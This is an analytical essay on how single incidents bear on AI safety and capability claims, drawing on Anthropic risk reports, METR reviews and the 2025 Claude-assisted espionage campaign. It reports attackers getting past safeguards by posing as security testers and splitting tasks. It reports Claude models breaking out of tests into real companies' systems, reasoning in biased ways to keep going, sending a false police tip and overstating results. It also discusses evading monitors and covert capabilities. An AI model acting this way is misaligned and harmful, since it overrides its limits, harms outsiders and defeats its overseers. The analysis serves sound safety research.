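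The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts. DeepMind could also reply that the CrowdStrike case was an accident, and that no one there could have relied on a harmful update getting through. That reply works only if "cannot" denies reliable success. DeepMind's wording denies any success, and a model with many chances to submit changes might need only one to get through.

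The reviewers also wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They noted that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a product more useful. DeepMind is therefore working to build abilities that its safety case depends on the model lacking.

### Sixteen members of staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic made a capability-absence claim about automating research. It said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so, and it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low.

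Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so those tests could no longer provide the failures needed to argue that the model lacked it. According to the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 respondents could have chosen this answer while believing the chance was 40%, and a 40% chance would not make the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

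Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one participant had never directly answered, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. Still, following up only with people whose answers imply danger can only make the model look safer.

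METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. The lack of reports is some evidence, because many companies would like to automate their research. It is far from conclusive, since a company that succeeded might not announce it. The claim was probably true, even though Anthropic's argument did not support it.

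METR also objected that research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. No amount of testing could answer this objection, because the claim that a model cannot fully automate research could be true and still fail to show that the risk is low.

Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, says the August edition still rated the risk "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because models now scored at the top of even the best task-based tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it considered it plausible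 that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

By then the threshold concerned AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed its staff. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works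 at METR, concluded from the assessment that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a financial filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the filing relied on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

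Nobody refuted the February claim about Opus 4.6, and it may well have been true. By November, Anthropic had given up its assurance that its research as a whole was below the threshold, although no single case had disproved it. A doubling of pace has to be measured, and no single piece of work by a model could show that it had happened. Anthropic relied on a trend, which was probably the only way it could learn in time, because seeing a model automate research outright would come too late to serve as an early warning.

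### What falls with the claim

Suppose investigators establish that the assistant found the flaw in the hospital's login page and got in without help. That one demonstration refutes claim (c). The developer had inferred that the assistant lacked this skill because it failed every test of it before release. Since the assistant had the skill, either one of the other assumptions in that inference is false, or the assistant succeeds so rarely that the testers missed it by chance.

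How many other claims the break-in damages depends on why the original claim failed. Suppose the testers gave the model a simple toolkit, while the intruder used one that let the model keep notes between attempts. Then the testers' elicitation was too weak. If the developer used the same simple toolkit to conclude that the assistant can't write a computer virus, and that neither its cheaper sister model nor next year's prototype can break into anything, the break-in undercuts all three claims. It doesn't rebut them, because nobody has seen the models do these things, but failure with the simple toolkit is no longer a good reason to believe that a model lacks a skill.

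If the practice programs were unlike real login pages, the doubt is narrower. It extends to every model the developer tested on those programs, but only to claims about breaking in. If the testers were merely unlucky, hardly anything else should change, because 30 failures never ruled out a 10% success rate and a careful reader would already have allowed for that. If the developer gave the assistant a web browser after the tests, the results may have been right about the earlier version, and the doubt extends only to other systems that gained a browser after testing.

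At first the developer won't know which explanation is right, but some doubt should still spread to other models that failed the same test. Suppose an assessor gives any model a 20% chance of having the skill. She is 90% sure that the test method is sound, which means it misses only 1 in 50 of the models that have the skill, while an unsound method would miss 3 in 5. Two models fail the test, and she now gives each about a 2% chance of having the skill. Then one of them demonstrates it. Her confidence in the method falls to about 21%, and the chance that the other model has the skill rises to about 10%, even though nobody has observed anything new about that model.

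Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers draw exercises from public collections and cite their adherence to outside guidelines as evidence of good elicitation. This makes tests easier to compare and harder to rig. But if one developer's model shows a skill that these methods missed, every developer who used them loses some support for its own claims.

One successful difficult attack may also refute several claims that the same model can't carry out easier ones. By the template's reasoning, a model that can't carry out simple attacks can't carry out difficult ones, so a model that carries out a difficult attack can also carry out simple ones. If the model does fail at the simple attacks, the ranking of attacks by difficulty is wrong, and the developer can no longer rule out difficult attacks by testing only the easiest.

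Even if one demonstration discredits the tests, a developer can still claim that a model lacks a skill when the claim rests on other evidence. A small model that can't write a working program of any kind won't break into hospitals' computer systems, whatever toolkit it has. A demonstration by one version of a model also doesn't refute the same claim about the next version. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, some maths questions that a model had solved once to four times in 256 attempts became harder for it after further training, and it never solved 17% of them again.

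The break-in also gives the testers a working set-up, which they lacked before. They can rerun the tests on the other models with the intruder's toolkit. If those models still fail, that is better evidence that they lack the skill than the original failures were, because the testers now know that the method can reveal the skill in at least one model that has it.

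## Deciding whether a field event demonstrates a capability

One demonstration refutes a claim that a model cannot do something, so people have good reason to argue about whether a report describes such a demonstration. They argued at length over Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the attacks in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful had succeeded. It credited Claude with 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

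What a reported field event demonstrates depends on whether it happened, which model was involved, how much people and other tools contributed, whether safeguards were on, and whether it would happen again. A report that fails one of these checks can still defeat some safety claims.

### Did it happen?

A reported break-in can defeat a safety claim only if it happened. An investigator needs evidence from the victim's side to confirm it, because the model's own account may be wrong. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. In the hospital case, the investigator should check the commands in the chat session against the hospital's server logs.

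Outsiders couldn't do this for the 2025 campaign. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complaining that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same people attacked them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also found that the missing details left readers uncertain.

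The break-ins are credible, since Anthropic could see the sessions and notified the organisations affected. The 80 to 90% figure is harder to accept on trust. A developer may be embarrassed that criminals use its model, but it may also like people to think the model is powerful.

Anthropic was more open the next year. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise for several of them.

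### Which model did it?

Anthropic's 2025 report named the product the attackers used, Claude Code, but not the version of Claude they ran in it. The version matters because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, about two weeks after detecting the attacks. The system card, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, reported that expert testers had found Sonnet 4.5 "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". When news of the campaign broke, *baybar's shortform*, an online post, quoted this sentence and argued that it was wrong.

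The attackers can't have used a model that wasn't out yet, as baybar noted. To refute the claim about Sonnet 4.5, one has to assume that it can do whatever its predecessors could. This is plausible because Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the older Opus 4.1 on almost every cyber test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. It isn't certain, though, because further training sometimes makes a model lose a skill.

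Even without that premise, the campaign undercuts the claim. If an older model with lower scores could run these attacks, the new model's scores are no reason to think it couldn't. Anthropic had partly anticipated this, since the system card warns that better tools and repeated attempts might bring out abilities that existing tests miss.

Users don't always know which model they are using, either. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If a customer received a working exploit from "Kimi" in that period, Claude may have written it, in which case the exploit could refute a claim about Claude but wouldn't refute any claim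 about Kimi.

### Who did the work?

The share of the work that Anthropic credited to Claude depends on what one counts. In one example from the 2025 report, Claude spends one to four hours on an intrusion and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing it, so Claude's share of the time is 86% to 99%. But Klein said the hardest part was building the framework that gave Claude its tasks, and people did that. If the attacks took 1,000 hours of work and the framework another 500, 85% of the work on the attacks would be only 57% of the total. If one counts only the decisions about whom to attack, when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take, people made nearly all of them.

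Asking what each human contribution supplied is more useful than measuring the model's share of the work, because no percentage settles whether a model has a skill. Someone who clicks "approve" only gives permission, and the model is no less able without it. But weeding out false results adds skill, because the attack would otherwise stall on passwords that don't work. People in this campaign both gave approval and weeded out false results.

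In Anthropic's example, however, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and confirmed that it worked, all before the human review. If that is accurate, Claude did this without human skill once it had a target and the framework.

Whether the framework counts as help depends on the resources stated in claim (c). If they include a toolkit that a skilled team could build, an event like this refutes the claim. If they include only the testers' simple toolkit, the claim survives, but it gives a hospital little assurance against attackers who can build a better one.

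One reply to baybar pointed out that the attackers relied on standard open-source tools, so the operation may not have been "advanced". This doesn't rescue the sentence in the system card. A model that is unable to do A or B is unable to do either:

¬(A ∨ B) is the same as ¬A ∧ ¬B

A mostly autonomous attack would refute the claim even if it were crude. A more relevant reply was that Anthropic may already have known of the campaign when it finished the system card, and may not have considered it mostly autonomous. A developer who uses a phrase like "mostly autonomous" should say beforehand which human contributions would disqualify an attack.

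### Were the safeguards on?

A developer might claim that its model cannot write a working exploit even without safeguards, or only that it cannot do so as deployed. If a researcher removes the safeguards and gets a working exploit, that refutes the first claim but not the second. If a user gets one from the deployed product, that refutes both, because removing the safeguards is unlikely to make the model less capable.

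The safeguards were on in the 2025 campaign. The attackers got past them by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attacks into tasks that each looked harmless. The campaign therefore counts against both kinds of claim, but not against the weaker claim that Anthropic eventually notices a sustained attack.

In a biology case from the 2026 report, a researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they gave "primarily clerical" help. The case gives some support to the claim that the stronger models, deployed with their filters in place, can't help with such work. It doesn't show what those models could do without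 filters. Anthropic also says it can no longer offer the assurance it once gave about its older models.

### Would it happen again?

A single success refutes the claim that no attempt succeeds, even if nobody can repeat it, but it may not refute weaker claims. Anthropic reported a handful of successes without giving a number. This paragraph assumes there were four and counts each of the 30 targets as one attempt. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more successes would be about 0.04%, so the campaign refutes a claim that denies repeatable success. It doesn't refute a claim that the success rate is below 1 in 8, because at exactly that rate the chance of four or more successes is about 53%. Murray suggests that Claude's tendency to invent results may explain why so few attacks worked.

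By September 2026, such attacks were clearly not flukes. One attacker found a method that worked and tried it on about 30 AI companies in four days. Another used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress, then used the exploit to break into at least four sites.

The two reports affect the various capability-absence claims differently:

| Claim | After November 2025 | After September 2026 |
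|---|---|---|
| Claude can't find and exploit a flaw in a real system once it has a target | Refuted, if the attackers' framework is in scope | Refuted, even with frameworks anyone can download |
| Claude can't do so as deployed | Refuted | Refuted for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models; Anthropic found no such misuse of its Fable or Mythos models |
| Sonnet 4.5 can't run mostly autonomous attacks | Unsupported | Unsupported, and probably false |
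| Claude can't find flaws that nobody knew about | Not refuted | Refuted: a group in China used it to find several in a major security product |
| Claude can't run a whole campaign without people | Not refuted | Not refuted: people still chose targets and reviewed results |

The last claim has survived mainly because attackers like to make those decisions themselves, which is poor evidence that Claude couldn't make them.

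### What the attacker could have done anyway

Suppose the hospital break-in passes every check. The assistant did it alone with its safeguards on, and does it again whenever investigators replay the session on a copy of the server. Claim (c) is false, but an uplift claim might still be true. Uplift is a difference:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

The break-in is one success with the model. Without the model, the intruder might have got in just as easily using a free scanning tool, or might have failed, and the chat session would look the same either way. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised this objection to the 2025 report, writing that readers still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

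Klein answered, in effect, that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This informed estimate doesn't imply much uplift for this group, because a state can hire ten people. The same saving in labor could be decisive for a lone criminal.

The share of work a model does is therefore a poor guide to uplift. The Sonnet 4.5 system card notes that a model might uplift the most sophisticated attackers while doing a smaller part of an attack. A model that does 5% of the work may give them all the help they need if it finds the one flaw they couldn't.

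In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and tries to gauge this by speed, scale and depth. On speed, one attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. On scale, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Depth is harder to define, but seems to cover both how far attackers get into a system and how well they understand it. For example, Russian spies who had stolen the software for a drone's vision system spent several days working out its design and suppliers.

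These figures describe what people did with Claude, but not how long the same people would have taken, or how far they would have got, without it. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier. That may well be right, but it is again an estimate of what people could have done without Claude.

It also matters whether "without" means without one particular model or without any AI. One platform for biologists in the 2026 report automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so its users would still have had AI without Claude. Someone deciding whether to release one model needs to know what it adds to the models people already have, which may be far less than AI adds as a whole.

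A sound comparison gives similar people the same tasks and the same time, randomly assigns who gets the model, and defines success in advance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study that came close to this. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. The models had no safety classifiers, so the study did not measure how much the public versions help. It also compared using the models with using the internet alone, not with using last year's models.

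Even a study of this size can miss a large difference between the groups. If the groups were about equal in size and 20% of the internet group completed a task, the AI group's true success rate would have to be about 41% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) adds two more groups, experts and AI models working alone. These comparisons can show whether novices with AI reach expert level, and whether they do better or worse than the model alone. By contrast, in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one beginner with an AI hacking framework tried to match the 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. With only one person using the AI, nobody can separate the tool's effect from that person's talent or persistence.

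A field event can defeat an uplift claim if people hardly ever succeed without the model. Suppose 1 unaided novice in 10,000 can break into a hospital's network, and a developer claims that its model at most doubles this rate. If 20 novices try with the model and one gets in, that is evidence against the claim, because the chance of any of them succeeding would be only about 0.4% even at double the unaided rate. But if 10,000 novices tried, doubling the rate would produce two successes on average. A single success is therefore hard to interpret, because investigators rarely know how many people tried.

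### What doctors learn from one patient

Medicine has a long experience of judging single cases. Doctors often first learn of a drug's side effects from reports on individual patients, which they generally treat as poor evidence, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some reports are good enough to establish by themselves that a drug caused a harm. They describe four types:

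- The drug is physically present in the damage, as when a kidney stone consists mostly of triamterene, a drug that increases urine flow.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers where aspirin touched the skin of the mouth.
- A test reproduces the reaction. To check for an allergy that needs sunlight, doctors can compare skin patches with and without the drug, and with and without light.
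- The patient has an infection, and the same organism turns up in the medicine.

Investigators of AI incidents can look for similar evidence. A program on the hospital's server that is identical to one the assistant wrote in the chat is like the triamterene stone. Investigators can also run a version of the skin test by trying the intruder's toolkit with the assistant and then with a much weaker model. If the intrusion succeeds both times, the assistant contributed little.

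Aronson and Hauben warn against blaming a drug that was present but did not cause the harm. A kidney stone that contains only a little triamterene, for example, may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later. Likewise, investigators may know from a log that an attacker used a model during a break-in, but the attacker may have used it only to translate the ransom note.

However good a case report is, doctors still need separate studies to find out how common the reaction is. Similarly, an exploit that matches the chat refutes (c) but adds only one to the count for (b). It is also weaker evidence of uplift than the stone is of the drug's role, because a triamterene stone could not have formed without triamterene, whereas the intruder might have found another way in without the assistant.

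### When nobody reports anything

METR counted the lack of reported demonstrations as evidence about sabotage as well as about automated research. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by sabotage was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations. This mattered because METR had found very little other evidence in Anthropic's report of any upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

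*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) explains when a lack of evidence for something is evidence against it. The lack of bear tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, because a bear would probably have left tracks. But someone has to have looked for tracks, and their absence is no evidence if a friend in the cabin likes to cover them up. Similarly, a lack of reported demonstrations supports a capability-absence claim to the extent that, if the claim were false, a demonstration would probably have occurred and people would have noticed it.

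Suppose an assessor gives a model a 20% chance of having a dangerous skill. If it has the skill, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the public would have heard of a demonstration by now. Since nobody has, she should lower her estimate to about 5%. But for the public to hear of a demonstration, someone has to try it, they have to succeed, someone has to notice, and the story has to become public. If these steps have chances of 90%, 90%, 50% and 50%, the chance of a public report is only about 20%, and her estimate should fall only to about 17%.

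Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account, in which people can rely on not having heard something only if they have a source that reliably covers such matters and enough time has passed for the news to reach them. A few weeks may be enough for a dramatic feat by an ordinary user, who will probably post about it the same day, but not for espionage. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025 and announced it in November, so the public silence in October was no evidence that such a campaign hadn't happened.

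A lack of reported attacks can also mean that nobody had the chance to use the model for one. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The fact that this criminal carried out no attacks with the model is no evidence about what it can do.

In METR's case, weeks of public use are fairly good evidence against abilities that users would want to show off, but weaker evidence against sabotage, because a model capable of subtle sabotage might also be able to hide it. METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests, and recommended raising Claude Code monitoring coverage from 10% to nearly 100%. A perfect monitor that reads a random 10% of sessions has a 10% chance of catching a single act of sabotage, and a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten in separate sessions.

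METR also objected that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Without such predictions, a user might demonstrate an important ability and nobody would notice.

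## One set of incidents, several claims: Anthropic in 2026

In March, METR (2026) took some comfort from the weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. Two months earlier, an early version of that model had broken into outside organisations' systems during a test, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. METR's statement was true because it was about public use, though METR might have taken less comfort if it had known about the break-in.

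The January break-in is one of four that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The four bear on universal, rate and capability-absence claims. Within six weeks, Anthropic changed its view of what kind of failure they were.

### From July to October

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations.

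All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models also ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its public products, since the tests were meant to show what the models could do.

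On 14 August, Anthropic published its risk report, which raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models. On 9 September, it published a long assessment of the incidents and added the one from January, which its first search had missed. Staff had found it while gathering records for METR. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the situation |
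|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Had tried to abandon the task and couldn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target; took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but went on attacking it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
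| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fifth, separate case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic did not cover this case in its September assessment.

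On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed milder behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effect and were much less severe than the break-ins.

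### "You do not have internet access"

The statement that the test environments had no internet access is a universal claim, so a single live connection refutes it. The claim would have been false even if Claude had never used the connection. It had been false since January at the latest, but Anthropic learned this only in late July.

Anthropic relied on this claim when it decided the tests were safe to run. In July it wrote that testing models without their usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When the claim about the configuration failed, little else supported the claim that the tests were safe.

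Claude relied on it too. The prompt supplied the premise, and an inference follows from it:

no internet access → whatever the model can reach is simulated

A model that accepts the premise will treat a real company's website as fake. If it finds something plainly real, though, it can conclude from this that the premise is false. The research model eventually did so, whereas Mythos 5 kept the premise and explained the evidence away.

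Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction is neither true nor false, so a wrong network setting can't falsify it. It also gives the model no reason to think that a website it finds is fake. Anthropic also wants testers to check the configuration before every evaluation, which is feasible because the list of environments is short.

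The incidents did not refute the claim that Claude can't break out of a properly sealed environment, because Claude used a connection that people had left open. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of theirs. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs such tests. It did find more configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

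### Four in 481 million

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. This low rate doesn't measure how Claude behaves, because Claude had no opportunity to attack anyone in nearly all of those transcripts. Anthropic deliberately searched a broad set that included training exercises, logs from subordinate agents, and tests unrelated to hacking.

A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. But a web address in a transcript doesn't mean that the model was online, so 9.2 million is also far too large a denominator. The possible rates differ enormously:

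| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| 4 incidents in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| 4 incidents in 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 6 runs with a break-in among the 141,006 searched in July | 1 in 23,500 |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a replication of its incident | about 4 in 5 |

Measuring how often Claude attacks real systems when it comes upon them during a hacking exercise requires counting only the runs in which it came upon them. The four incidents include seven runs in which Claude attacked real systems, which would be 1% of the total if it came upon such systems in 700 runs and half if it did so in 14.

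The count of incidents may be too low as well. The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four, if it caught or missed each one independently. Anthropic also widened the search after learning of these four, so it knew what to look for.

The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's attempt to reproduce the behaviour. Staff built a faulty capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30%. Every run puts the model in the relevant position, so the total number of runs is the right denominator. Any claim that Mythos 5 rarely harms outsiders in that position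 is therefore false, at least in simulation.

Finding this out would not have taken many runs of the right test. At a rate of 30%, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful action, and at 80%, two runs have a 96% chance. Anthropic had run an enormous number of tests before July, but never a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution in scope.

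The 30% figure is harder to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might stop if the target were real. But Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when it was attacking real companies, so the statement gives little assurance that the target is simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

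Nor do the rates in the replication apply directly to the public. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a claim about a product of two factors:

rate of harm = P(situation arises) × P(harm | situation)

Suppose 1 session in 10 million puts a model in such a situation, and the model does harm in 80% of those sessions. The overall rate is then 0.8 in 10 million, which satisfies a limit of 1 in 10 million. If customers start running three times as many hacking exercises, the rate rises to 2.4 in 10 million and the claim is false, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who relies on these situations being rare needs to keep measuring how often they occur.

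The October cases are relevant to that factor. Sending a false tip to the police has no obvious connection with hacking, so Claude evidently oversteps in other settings too. These cases don't add to a count of severe harms, but they would all count if the claim were that Claude seldom works around a restriction. Testing that claim would again require finding the right denominator for the rate.

### Operational failure or misalignment

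In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around a model.) On this account people had misinformed Claude and it had made an arguably reasonable mistake. A claim about Claude's conduct would then survive, if it took the form:

Claude knows the target is real → Claude stops

A conditional of this kind is false only if Claude knows the company is real and continues anyway, so a model that honestly mistakes a real company for part of an exercise is not a counterexample.

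But there was already a counterexample in July. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and Anthropic reported that none of the four stopped for that reason. The claim survives only if it is narrowed to cases where Claude knows that nobody has authorised the attack. The September findings give this narrower claim some support. When staff replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

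Mythos 5 is a harder case because it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. In September, after several experiments had changed its view, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

In one test, staff took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently in the middle of a task.

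In another experiment, staff replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, and strengthened the signs that the situation was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at around 45%. If the model had acted this way because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour.

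Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays. A reminder to stay in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. The same break-ins now counted against claims that July's description had left alone:

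| Claim | On the July description | On the September description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude weighs evidence about its surroundings fairly | Not refuted: its mistake was arguably reasonable | Refuted for Mythos 5 |
| Claude won't risk harming outsiders to finish a task | Not refuted, except perhaps by Opus 4.7 | Refuted |
| Anthropic's newest model stops once it sees that a target is real | Supported by one case | Doubtful: in most replays the research model carried on |
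| Testing before release reveals misalignment this severe | Not considered | Refuted |

The September description is better supported because Anthropic had done the experiments by then, but it doesn't make the July description wrong about the cause. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. The harm required both an open connection and a model that would use it recklessly, so the incidents can defeat both a claim about the network and a claim about the model. By asking which kind of failure the incidents were "closer to", Anthropic made it easy to treat only one of these claims as defeated.

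The classification also determines whether Anthropic's formal argument about risk covers the incidents. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Zvi reads the August edition as excluding honest mistakes. Under the August wording, a model that attacks a real company by mistake is evidence about misalignment if it was reckless, but not if it was misinformed.

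So far Anthropic has done the classifying itself. By September it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October, three METR researchers published a review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they worked only from Anthropic's text. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from that text, but not whether Anthropic had described the incidents correctly. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

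### What the models could hide

The misalignment argument in the August report begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do.

This is a capability-absence claim with two hedges. "Strong" allows for weak covert capabilities, and "unlikely" makes the claim one about probability. If a model deceived every monitor for a month, that would refute "no model has strong covert capabilities". Strictly, it would not refute the claim that such capabilities are unlikely, just as rain does not refute a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. Nobody could go on relying on the claim after such a demonstration, but the hedge makes it hard to say how much evidence of a weaker kind would be enough to defeat it.

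As Zvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this claim were false. Anthropic goes on to argue that severe misalignment of a kind it doesn't know about is unlikely, partly because years of using and testing its models have not revealed any. It also argues that a model bent on causing a catastrophe would have to make several attempts, that staff or monitors would detect at least one, and that Anthropic could then step in. Both arguments infer that there is probably no such misalignment because none has been seen, which is sound only if the models are bad at hiding it.

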